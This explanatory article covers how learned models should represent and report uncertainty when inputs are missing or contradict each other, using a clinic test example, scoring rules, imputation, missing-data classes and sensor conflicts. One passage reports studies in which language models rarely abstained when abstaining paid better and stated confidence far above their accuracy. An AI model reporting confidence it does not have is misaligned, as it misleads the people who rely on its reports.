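# How learned models should represent and report uncertainty on contradictory or missing inputs

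## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about an input?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A hospital might train one on past patients' records to predict, from symptoms and test results, whether a new patient has a particular disease. Neural networks are the most common kind today, and they include the language models behind chatbots, which learned from text. If an input is incomplete or contradictory, the model usually still produces an output, which may not show that anything was wrong. Probability theory gives fairly definite answers about how sure a reasoner should be in such cases. Comparing those answers with what models do requires some terms, many of them from statistics and weather forecasting.

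A *missing input* is a piece of evidence that the model would normally use but has not received, such as a blood test the doctor never ordered. *Contradictory inputs* are pieces of evidence that support incompatible answers, such as a positive result from one laboratory and a negative result from another for the same patient on the same day. An *ambiguous input* is a single piece of evidence that fits several answers, such as a home test strip with a line so faint that one nurse reads it as positive and another as negative. The category can depend on how the evidence is recorded. The model receives contradictory inputs if both nurses write down their readings of the faint strip, and a missing input if they throw the strip away and write nothing.

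### A disease and a test

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test gives the right result for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The 10% is the *prior*, the probability of an answer before seeing the evidence. The *posterior* is the probability after taking the evidence into account.

Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, and it is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability that something is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

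posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the rival answer is true. A positive result turns up in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so it changes the same starting odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%.

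Counting patients shows why the probability of being sick after a positive result is 50% rather than 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 healthy patients, 90 also test positive by mistake. Half of the 180 positive results therefore come from sick patients.

So far, no input has been missing or contradictory. Now suppose that nobody did the test. The model could report 10%, since there is no new evidence. It could report 50%, because the result might have gone either way. Or it could report a third number, because a doctor who skips a test may have had a reason. Suppose instead that the patient took two such tests and they disagreed. At least one of them is wrong, and it is not obvious whether the model should return to the prior, split the difference or give no number. A report of 50% is tempting in both cases, but it is also the correct report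 after one ordinary positive result. This suggests that a single number may not show whether evidence is missing or contradictory.

### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for a graduate course at New York University, gives Shannon's formula:

H = −Σ p log p

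The sum is over the possible outcomes, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. For a 50/50 distribution, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. For a 10/90 distribution, it gives 0.332 + 0.137, or about 0.47 bits.

The positive result in the example therefore raised the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1, leaving the doctor less sure even though the evidence was sound. A negative result, which 82% of patients get, lowers the entropy to about 0.1 bits. The average over both results is about 0.26 bits, so the test is still informative overall. But a designer who treated every rise in entropy as a sign of a faulty input would flag every patient who tests positive.

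### Calibration

Low entropy is not useful if the model is wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among all patients to whom it gives probability s of disease, a share s should have it. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Studies of neural networks often check only the probability of the most likely answer. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and consider it much weaker than checking the whole distribution.

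*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a looser definition of calibration, under which the predicted probabilities for any chosen set of events should add up to the number that occur. If a model predicts 0.6 for each of 100 events, about 60 should occur. Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of cases. A model can be calibrated over all of a clinic's patients but not over those without a test result, if its errors on those patients cancel against its errors on the others.

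Calibration is also easy to achieve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts 0.3 every day of the year. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a program at the clinic that prints 10% for every patient without reading the record is just as well calibrated as one that reads the result and prints 50% or 1.2%.

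This loophole is a problem when inputs are missing. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) considers the same question under several "evidence states", each with a different part of the evidence present, and measures how often a language model answers correctly from each. A confidence score that gave every state the average success rate for its question would be calibrated, but it would be the same whether or not the decisive laboratory result was present. The paper therefore also requires that confidence should rise and fall by as much as the chance of a correct answer does when evidence is added or removed.

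### Scores that reward honesty

A good measure should penalize both miscalibrated and uninformative reports. *Proper scoring rules* do this. Their expected score is best when the forecaster reports the probability it actually holds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier's 1950 work on scoring forecasts in a way that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Both scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

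The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the forecaster's actual probability is q. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap is zero only when p = q. The *log score* is −log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting the slope with respect to p to zero again gives p = q. Some scores that look sensible lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster whose actual probability is 10% does best to report 0. The expected penalty is then 0.10, compared with 0.18 for honestly reporting 10%.

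For a patient whose probability of disease is 10%, such as one about whom the clinic knows nothing but the prior, the expected penalties are these:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.730 | 3.00 |

The honest report has the best expected score in both columns. Its expected log score is the entropy of the 10/90 distribution, which is the penalty that remains when a forecaster has the right probability and reports it. The two scores rank the other reports differently. A flat "no disease" is much better than 50% by the Brier score, but it is the worst possible report by the log score, because one sick patient makes the penalty infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even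 with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on the use.

Proper scores also measure the two faults separately. If a model reports 90% after every positive result, its average Brier score among those patients is 0.41. Of that, 0.16 is *calibration loss*, the squared gap between 0.9 and the true 0.5, which recalibration can remove. The remaining 0.25 is *refinement loss*, which comes from giving the same number to patients whose outcomes differ, and only more evidence can reduce it. Over all the clinic's patients, the program that always prints 10% has a Brier score of 0.090, and the program that uses the test result has a score of about 0.055. Both have zero calibration loss, so the difference is entirely in refinement loss.

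### How a neural network arrives at a probability

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number for each possible answer. These numbers, called *logits*, can be negative and need not add up to anything. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Many other functions would also do this. Cho derives this one from *maximum entropy*, the rule that picks the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that meet the known constraints. He looks for the probabilities that maximize the expected logit plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit.

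With two answers, only the difference between the logits matters. That difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying odds becomes adding logits. A network that had learned the clinic example perfectly would start at −2.2, the logarithm of 1/9, add 2.2 for a positive result and arrive at 0, which softmax converts to 50%. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the listed answers, the output can't include "this record is unusable" unless the designers list it as an answer.

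Training determines the logits. The usual method adjusts the network to lower its *cross-entropy*, another name for the log score, averaged over the training examples. The argument for honest reporting still applies, with the frequencies in the training data replacing the forecaster's actual probability. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, a model that can set its output separately for each context. The best output for a context is then the proportions in which the outcomes followed it in training, which is 50% for patients with a positive test. The proof assumes that each context occurred at least once. If every patient in the training data had a test result, a record with an empty test field has no proportions to match, and training does not constrain this simple model's output for that record.

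Real networks share their parameters between contexts, so only a weaker result holds for them in general. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*, start from the fact that at the end of successful training the loss has zero slope in every parameter, including the biases, which are constants the last layer adds to the logits. Zero slope in a class's bias means that the predicted probabilities of that class, summed over the training set, equal the number of training examples in the class. If 10% of the training patients were sick, the network's average predicted probability of disease on those patients is 10%. In simulations with one class ten times as common as the other, a ratio that should equal 10 as a consequence averaged 10.05 for logistic regression and 10.12 for a small neural network.

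This pull towards class frequencies affects average outputs but does not determine the output for any individual patient. Li and colleagues calculate that when one class is ten times as common as the other, a network that gives members of the common class an average probability of 0.92 for their own class gives members of the rare class an average of only 0.2 for theirs, and so misses most of them. Developers often respond by giving rare cases more weight in training. In the clinic, counting each sick patient nine times would be equivalent to training on a population that is half sick, and would raise the ideal output after a positive test from 50% to 90%. This may help to find sick patients, but the output would no longer be the probability of disease among the clinic's actual patients.

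### Representing, reporting and acting

A doctor may privately put the chance of disease at 50%, tell the patient that it is probably nothing, and still order a biopsy. The same distinction between representation, report and action applies to learned models. A system's representation is the information in its internal state that bears on the answer. Its report is the probability or phrase it outputs. Its action is to answer, abstain, ask for the missing test or guess.

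A language model's confidence can be obtained by asking the model to state it in words or figures, or by reading the probabilities that softmax assigns to the possible next words. Li, Shung and Stadie point out that when a model writes that it is 80% confident, it is unclear whether to trust the 80% or the probability with which the model produced that figure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions. Each helped predict whether the model would later abstain, even after accounting for the other, but the stated confidence was worse at predicting whether the answer was right.

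How far models' actions diverge from the uncertainty they report is disputed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made frequent abstention the best policy. Applying the best policy for them, based on their own stated confidence, improved their scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but did not act on it. The results clearly show a failure to abstain, but on HLE, the hardest set of questions, they give much weaker evidence that the models had useful information. Under high penalties, every model still averaged below zero with the best policy applied, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. Gemini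 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on these questions, with a typical gap of about 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds more consistency across a model's replies. The study put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all the replies, and for the most capable models it largely could. A number inferred from the stated probabilities ranked the decisions correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and the reverse worked too. Weaker models were much noisier. Because the hidden number is inferred from outputs, it shows that a model behaves as if it had a single degree of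 belief, but not what its internal state contains. The disagreement with Wang and colleagues probably comes partly from the choice of models, since several that Wang and colleagues tested were small ones from 2025. The task may also contribute, because betting on whether a patient is ill differs from declining to answer an exam question.

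## What should be believed when an input is missing?

If nobody tested the patient, and the omission had nothing to do with whether the patient was sick, the probability of disease is still 10%. Many programs that handle incomplete records produce a different number. The 10% figure is wrong, however, when the reason for the omission is connected with the disease.

### Averaging over the possible results

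A model that has learned to use the test can still make a prediction without it. It works out what it would predict for each result the test could have given, and weights each prediction by the probability of that result given the rest of the record. Statisticians call this *marginalizing* over the missing input. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, derive the formula, which for an input with a limited number of possible values is

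P(y | o) = Σ P(y | m, o) × P(m | o)

Here y is the answer, o is the observed part of the record, and the sum is over the values m that the missing input could have had. Each product is the probability of y and m together, so adding the products gives the probability of y alone.

At the clinic, 18% of patients would test positive and 82% negative. The posteriors are 50% and 1.2%, so the average is

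0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.012 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

The prior is always the average of the posteriors in this way, which is why a test that nobody has done cannot change it.

The weights depend on the rest of the record. Suppose the patient has a symptom that is six times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and that it has no other connection with the test result. The symptom alone raises the probability of disease to 40%. It also raises the probability that a test would be positive from 18% to 42%. Averaging the probability of disease over the two possible results with the new weights gives 40% again. A program that kept the old weights of 18% and 82% would get 21%, because it used the symptom to interpret each result but not to judge how likely each result was.

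### Filling in a best guess

Exact averaging requires a lot of computation when several inputs are missing, since ten yes-or-no tests have 1,024 possible combinations of results. The usual shortcut is *imputation*, replacing each missing value with a plausible one so that software designed for complete records can run.

A negative result is the most probable one at the clinic, so guessing it for an untested patient is reasonable, and right 82% of the time. The mistake is to then treat the guess as a result the laboratory reported. A program that does this gives every untested patient a 1.2% probability of disease, which implies about 12 sick patients in every 1,000, when in fact 100 are sick. Its expected log score is 0.65 bits, worse than the 0.47 bits it would get by reporting the prior.

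Filling in the average result doesn't solve the problem. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, the average is 0.18, and a network that has learned the clinic example perfectly would turn this value into a probability of about 2.7%. The network's output is not a straight-line function of the test result, so its output for the average input differs from its average output. In a simpler example from Josse and colleagues, an input is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is its square plus some noise. The best prediction without the input is the average square, 1/3, but squaring the average input, 1/2, gives 1/4. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) mentions a medical example of the same error. Replacing each missing body mass index with the value expected for that person underestimates how many people are obese, because expected values are less extreme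 than real ones.

*Multiple imputation* fills each gap several times with values drawn at random, in proportion to their probability given the rest of the record. It then makes a prediction with each value and averages the predictions. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible prediction under three conditions: the model is right about complete records, the draws come from the correct distribution, and whether an input is missing depends only on other inputs that are always present.

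The uncertainty that a single guess removes can be calculated. Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, a study of solar power forecasts, start from a standard identity for variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

Y is the outcome and Z stands for the missing values. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the missing values were known. The second is how much the prediction would vary with those values. For an untested patient at the clinic, with disease counted as 1 and health as 0, the identity is 0.090 = 0.055 + 0.035. A program that fills in one value sets the second term to zero. In the solar forecasts, this made the intervals too narrow, so those meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained at most about 85%.

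Pashmchi and colleagues found that five draws worked about as well as ten. That may not hold when one yes-or-no input matters a great deal. At the clinic, all five draws would be negative 37% of the time, and the program would then report 1.2%, just as if it had made a single guess.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* extends the idea to language models. It treats repeated answers from the same model as multiple imputations, and proposes the standard that their spread should increase as information is removed. This is a sensible test for averages but not for individual cases. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves that the average variance of the outcome never falls as more inputs go missing, provided that the gaps are unrelated to the inputs and don't otherwise affect the outcome. For a single patient, the variance can fall.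 A positive result at the clinic raises uncertainty, so removing it from the record should make a model more confident.

### When absence is evidence

Now suppose that doctors often skip the test for patients who look well, so it is missing for 20% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 sick ones and 540 healthy ones go untested. An untested patient therefore has a probability of disease of 20/560, or about 3.6%. The missing result is itself evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, which lowers the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:27.

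How doctors choose whom to test also affects how to read the results. They test 80 sick patients and 360 healthy ones, so 18% of tested patients are sick before any result is seen. A positive result raises this to 67% rather than 50%. A model that ignores how doctors choose will be wrong about both tested and untested patients. There is also less uncertainty about the untested patients, whose variance is 0.034, than about the tested patients, whose variance averages 0.072 even after the result is in.

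A missing test can also make disease more likely. Josse and colleagues note that some measurements are impractical on critically ill patients. If the clinic's test were missing for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, an untested patient would have a 25% probability of disease. The probability for an untested patient can therefore be 3.6%, 10% or 25%, depending on why the test is missing.

A model can learn what a missing input implies if its designers make the gap detectable, for instance by adding an input that records whether the test took place. Even filling every gap with the same constant can work. Josse and colleagues prove that this leads to the best possible predictions if developers fill gaps the same way in training and in use, and have enough data and a flexible enough learning method. Their proof covers a continuous input whose absence depends only on the other inputs. Because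 the input is continuous, real measurements almost never equal the constant, so the model can learn a separate prediction for it. With a yes-or-no test, the choice of constant matters more. Suppose half of the clinic's patients went untested at random and the clinic recorded them all as negative. Out of 1,000 patients, 910 would have a negative result on file, and 55 of those would be sick. The model would learn to give all 910 a 6% chance of being sick, which is too low for the untested patients and too high for those who tested negative.

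The best prediction depends on the whole missingness pattern, the record of which inputs are present and which are absent. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) points out that d inputs have 2^d possible patterns, so 20 inputs have more than a million. Most of these will be rare or absent in any training set, which limits what a model can safely conclude about them. Zaffran and colleagues consider methods that return a set of possible answers and guarantee, for every missingness pattern, that the set contains the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose such a method has 10,000 training records and makes no assumptions about how the gaps arise. By their theorem, for a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the set must include each possible answer at least 89% of the time, so at the clinic it would usually contain both "sick" and "healthy".

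### Three classes of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided the ways in which data go missing into three classes, and statisticians still use them.

| Class | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | None of the values | A freezer fails and ruins some of the samples |
| Missing at random | Only values that are in the record | Doctors test only patients over 60, and every record includes the patient's age |
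| Missing not at random | Possibly the missing values themselves | The laboratory loses positive results more often than negative ones |

The name of the second class is misleading, since a rule that nobody under 60 gets the test is not random in the ordinary sense. But the patient's age fully explains why the result is missing, so a model that takes age into account can average over the possible results as before. If the designers remove age from the record, the missing result may become informative, because the patient is probably young.

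In the third class, averaging needs different weights. Suppose the laboratory loses 20% of positive results and 5% of negative ones. Out of 10,000 patients, it loses 360 positive results, half of them from sick patients, and 410 negative results, 5 of them from sick patients. The probability of disease after a lost result is then 185/770, or 24%. The loss is connected with the disease only through the test result, so it is informative only to a doctor who doesn't know that result. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) makes the general point that the best prediction may depend on the missingness pattern even when the outcome does not depend on it directly.

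Rubin's classes give no special role to the answer that a model is trying to predict. Zaffran and colleagues suggest that, for prediction, the link between the gaps and the answer may matter even more than the link between the gaps and the inputs. For example, if the doctors who skip healthy-looking patients go by symptoms in the record, the data are missing at random, and a model that uses those symptoms can ignore the gap. But if the doctors go by an impression that nobody writes down, the gap is the only trace of that impression in the record.

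### Coarsening at random

Incomplete evidence usually rules out some possibilities and leaves several others. Grünwald and Halpern (2002), in *Updating Probabilities*, study an observer who learns that the true state lies in some set U. A missing input, such as a blank test field, is the extreme case, because U then contains every state.

The observer could update in two ways. The first uses what Grünwald and Halpern call the *naive space*, which contains only the possible states of the world. The observer rules out the states outside U and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The second uses the *sophisticated space*, which contains every possible combination of a state and an observation. Here the observer takes into account both that U is true and that they learned U rather than something else.

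The two methods agree if the data satisfy a condition called *coarsening at random*. For every pair of states w and w′ in U that have a positive probability,

P(observing U | w) = P(observing U | w′)

The equation requires the observation to be equally likely in each of the remaining states. Grünwald and Halpern credit Gill, van der Laan and Robins with the theorem that the two methods give the same answer after observing U exactly when this equation holds. The ratio of the equation's two sides is the likelihood ratio of the observation, and by Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between w and w′ unchanged. At the clinic where doctors skip healthy-looking patients, the two sides are 20% and 60%, so the condition fails.

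### The three prisoners

An old puzzle shows how much this can matter. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each has an equal chance of being the one who goes free. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. He argues that he will learn nothing about his own fate, since at least one of the other two must die. The jailer names b. Only a and c could now go free, so a's chance seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

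This is the answer from the naive space. The correct answer depends on how the jailer chooses a name. If c is going free, the jailer has to name b. If a is going free, the jailer can name either b or c. Let r be the probability that he names b in that case. Then

P(a goes free | jailer names b) = (1/3 × r) / (1/3 × r + 1/3) = r / (1 + r)

The same calculation for the other name gives (1 − r) / (2 − r).

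| r | a's chance if the jailer names b | a's chance if the jailer names c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Prisoner a's argument is correct only if r is 1/2. The naive answer of 1/2 can't be correct for both names, because it is correct for b only if r is 1, and then hearing c would mean certain death for a. If a has no reason to think the jailer favors either name, he can average over the possible values of r. This is equivalent to setting r to 1/2, so his chance of survival stays at 1/3.

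The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant's door corresponds to prisoner a, and the host corresponds to the jailer. Switching wins with probability 1/(1 + r). This is 2/3 if the host picks at random when both other doors hide goats, and it is never less than 1/2.

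Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random holds rather rarely. The only arrangement that guarantees it is one in which the possible observations never overlap. The jailer's two possible answers do overlap, because both leave open that a goes free. With two overlapping observations, the condition can hold for both only if the overlap is certain or impossible. (They find that updating by relative entropy, a generalization of conditioning, agrees with the sophisticated answer even less often.)

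The condition does hold in some important cases, such as when something unrelated to the state of the world decides which sensor to read and that sensor reports accurately. For example, a clinic would satisfy it by tossing a coin to decide whether to run a perfectly accurate test. It is less clear how common such cases are. For records with only some fields missing, the shorter version of the paper says the condition "often" still holds, and the longer version changes this to "sometimes".

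Working in the sophisticated space is not always practical either, because the prisoner would need to know what the jailer would have said in every situation and may not think about this until after the jailer has spoken.

### When nobody knows the reason

The observed data often don't show why a value is missing. This matters less if the clinic eventually finds out which of its patients were sick, tested or not. A model can then learn that 3.6% of the untested were sick, even if the records don't include the reasons they went untested. That estimate holds only as long as the reasons stay the same. If the doctors start testing everyone and only laboratory accidents leave gaps, the right figure becomes 10%, but a model trained on the old records will still report 3.6%.

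The problem is worse when the outcome is missing too. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before their final blood pressure measurement. Suppose 80 of 100 patients finish, and their blood pressure falls by 10 points on average. If the drug worked equally well for the dropouts, the average fall across all patients is 10 points. If it did nothing for them, the average is 8, and if their blood pressure rose by 10 points, it is 6. The trial's data fit all three possibilities equally well. Grünwald and Halpern also mention a real study whose physicians judged the effect on dropouts to be very different.

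Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that when the number of possible observations is finite, any set of frequencies for them is compatible with coarsening at random, so collecting more observations can never rule it out. Grünwald and Halpern reply that there may still be other reasons to disbelieve it. If, among many jailers in the puzzle, half named b and half named c, coarsening at random could hold only if prisoner a always went free or never did. Someone who knows that a goes free a third of the time can therefore reject it, but they can't learn that from the jailers' answers.

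Analysts can work out how the conclusion varies over the plausible reasons the input is missing, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. For the clinic, let k be the likelihood ratio of a missing test. The probability of disease for an untested patient is then k/(k + 9). If k could be between 1/3 and 3, the probability could be between 3.6% and 25%, and an analyst can report that range along with the 10% for k = 1.

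Grünwald and Halpern also mention a Bayesian version, due to Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein, which puts a prior on how far the data depart from coarsening at random. Suppose that the clinic's two explanations for a missing test, that doctors skip patients who look healthy or that they spare the critically ill, are equally probable before anyone sees whether this patient was tested. The test is then missing for an average of 40% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so its absence is no evidence either way and the probability that the patient is sick is again 10%. A doctor who sees only that figure would not know that asking a colleague why the test was skipped could change it to 3.6% or 25%.

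## What should be believed when inputs contradict each other?

If a patient takes two of the clinic's tests and the results disagree, the probability of disease goes back to 10%. The positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and the negative result multiplies them by 1/9, so the two likelihood ratios cancel in either order and the odds return to 1 to 9.

Counting patients gives the same answer. If 1,000 patients take both tests, 18 of the 100 sick ones get one positive and one negative result, and so do 162 of the 900 healthy ones. Of these 180 patients, 10% are sick. Treating the results as two opposing votes would give 50%, which ignores how rare the disease is. Averaging the posteriors for a single positive and a single negative result, 50% and 1.2%, gives about 26%, which is also wrong. Averaging is appropriate when a result is unknown, but here both results are known, so the model has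 to multiply their likelihood ratios.

The cancellation is exact only because the test is equally good at recognizing sick and healthy patients. Suppose it gave false positives for 1% of healthy patients and still missed 10% of sick ones. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of 90, and a negative result one of about 0.1. Together, one positive and one negative result would multiply the odds of disease by about 9 and raise its probability to 50%, because the negative result is more likely to be the mistake.

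Disagreement can also be evidence about the tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the clinic's batch of test kits has spoiled and gives results at random. Spoiled kits disagree half the time and good kits 18% of the time, so one contradictory pair raises the chance of a bad batch to about 13%. The probability of disease is still 10%, but the next result from the same batch should count for less. A positive result on a third test would raise the probability of disease to 38%, compared with 45% for a patient whose only test was positive.

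### Unequal and related sources

Now suppose the prior is even and two sources disagree, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratios for the better source's answer are 9 and 1/4, so the odds are 9 to 4 in its favor, a probability of 69%. With the clinic's prior of 10%, the probability of disease would be 20% if the better test were positive and the other negative, and about 5% if the results were reversed.

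Several weak sources can outweigh a strong one. If two sources that are each right 80% of the time contradict one that is right 90% of the time, their combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, against 9 for the better source, and the probability that the better source is right falls to 36%.

This multiplication requires the sources to make their mistakes independently. For the clinic's two tests, with results r₁ and r₂, the condition is

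P(r₁, r₂ | sick) = P(r₁ | sick) × P(r₂ | sick)

and the same for healthy patients. Sources with a shared origin violate it. If the two weaker sources both copied the same report, they carry one likelihood ratio of 4 between them, and the better source's answer is back at 69%. A model that counted the report twice would favor the wrong side.

Partial copying is harder to spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the clinic's second result is a copy of the first, perhaps pasted into the record by a clerk. Two positive results then have a likelihood ratio of about 15.5 instead of 81, and the probability of disease is 63% instead of 90%. But if the results disagree, the second can't be a copy, so the two results cancel as before.

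### Two sensors that disagree

With measurements on a continuous scale, a standard model can hide a contradiction completely. Suppose two temperature sensors, each with a typical error of 1 degree, read 0 and 10. The usual assumption is that errors follow a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. If the true temperature is x, the density of a reading r is then proportional to exp(−(r − x)²/2). Under a *flat prior*, which treats every temperature as equally plausible, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two densities:

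exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(x − 10)²/2) = exp(−(x − 5)²) × exp(−25)

The factor exp(−(x − 5)²) is a bell curve centered at 5 with a standard deviation of 1/√2, or 0.71. Only the factor exp(−25) reflects the conflict, and it disappears when the model rescales the posterior to add up to one, because it doesn't depend on x. The posterior would have been exactly the same if both sensors had read 5. It gives an 84% probability that the temperature is within a degree of 5, although both sensors would then be off by at least four times their typical error.

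The model cannot infer that a sensor is broken. Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of being broken, and a broken sensor has normal errors with a standard deviation of 100 degrees. For each of the four combinations of working and broken sensors, the model multiplies the combination's prior probability by the probability density of a 10-degree difference between the readings. The variance of this difference is the sum of the sensors' variances, which is 2 if both work, 10,001 if one is broken and 20,000 if both are.

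| Case | Prior probability | Density of the gap | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9025 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹² | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1 in 100 million |
| Only the sensor that reads 0 works | 0.0475 | 0.0040 | 0.000189 | 49% |
| Only the sensor that reads 10 works | 0.0475 | 0.0040 | 0.000189 | 49% |
| Both are broken | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.000007 | 2% |

The posterior now has equal, narrow peaks at 0 and 10, with 2% of its probability spread over more than a hundred degrees. The probability that the temperature is within a degree of 5 has fallen from 84% to about 0.02%. But the mean is still 5, so a program that reported only the mean would print the same number as before.

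The exact chance of a breakdown matters little when the conflict is this large. If that chance were one in a million instead of 5%, the model would still assign a probability of more than 99.9% to one of the sensors being broken. The size of the gap between the readings matters much more. With a 5% chance of a breakdown and readings 3 degrees apart, the model assigns a 98.6% probability to both sensors working, and its temperature estimate is near the midpoint. That probability falls to 56% at 5 degrees apart and to about 7% at 6 degrees.

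A third sensor can break the tie. If it also reads 0, temperatures near 0 then have about 99.9% of the probability. This again assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one faulty cable could have made both sensors read 0, the third reading should count for much less.

### Which source gives way?

The possibility of a breakdown makes large errors less surprising. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, whose density falls slowly far from the center, can have a similar effect. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and Dennis Lindley in 1968. In 1973 Philip Dawid established conditions under which an observation far enough from the rest of the information has no effect on the posterior.

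Suppose one sensor has normal errors and reads 0. The other sensor's errors follow a Student distribution with one degree of freedom, which also looks like a bell curve but has tails that shrink only in proportion to 1/z², where z is the size of the error. The posterior's peak then depends on the second sensor's reading as follows:

| Reading of the second sensor | Peak if its errors are heavy-tailed | Peak if its errors are normal |
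|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50 |

When a model assumes normal errors, a more extreme reading always pulls the posterior further. The pull eventually weakens if the model assumes heavy-tailed errors, because one large error is then a more plausible explanation for the reading.

Andrade and O'Hagan use the term *credence* for the power at which a distribution's tails shrink. The Student distribution in the example has a credence of 2, and a normal distribution has infinite credence. When sources roughly agree, their variances determine how much weight each one gets. When they conflict, the source with lower credence loses its influence. If both sensors had the same Student errors, readings far apart would produce a posterior with two equal peaks. Independent sources that agree add their credences, so three such sensors have a combined credence of 6 and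 can outweigh a fourth that disagrees. If the sources had only copied one another, adding their credences would overstate the total.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of this work. When sources conflict, models with normal distributions typically place the posterior at a compromise between them, which can conflict with every source. Heavy-tailed models typically favor one source and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict becomes more extreme.

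These results hold in the limit, so they don't determine how a model handles a moderate conflict. They also depend on the far tails of the distribution. The model with breakable sensors isn't heavy-tailed in this sense, because a normal distribution has light tails even with a standard deviation of 100. If its two readings are more than about 400 degrees apart, the model assigns most of the probability to both sensors being broken, and its estimate returns to the midpoint with much more uncertainty.

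Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem offers at best partial rejection when the unknown quantity is a spread instead of a location. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a sensor's typical error is 1 or 2 degrees and considers the two equally probable. If the errors follow a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, a single enormous error makes 2 degrees about 16 times as probable as 1. The ratio never grows beyond that, whereas with normal errors it would grow without limit. But the error still has an effect, because a large error is always some evidence of a larger spread.

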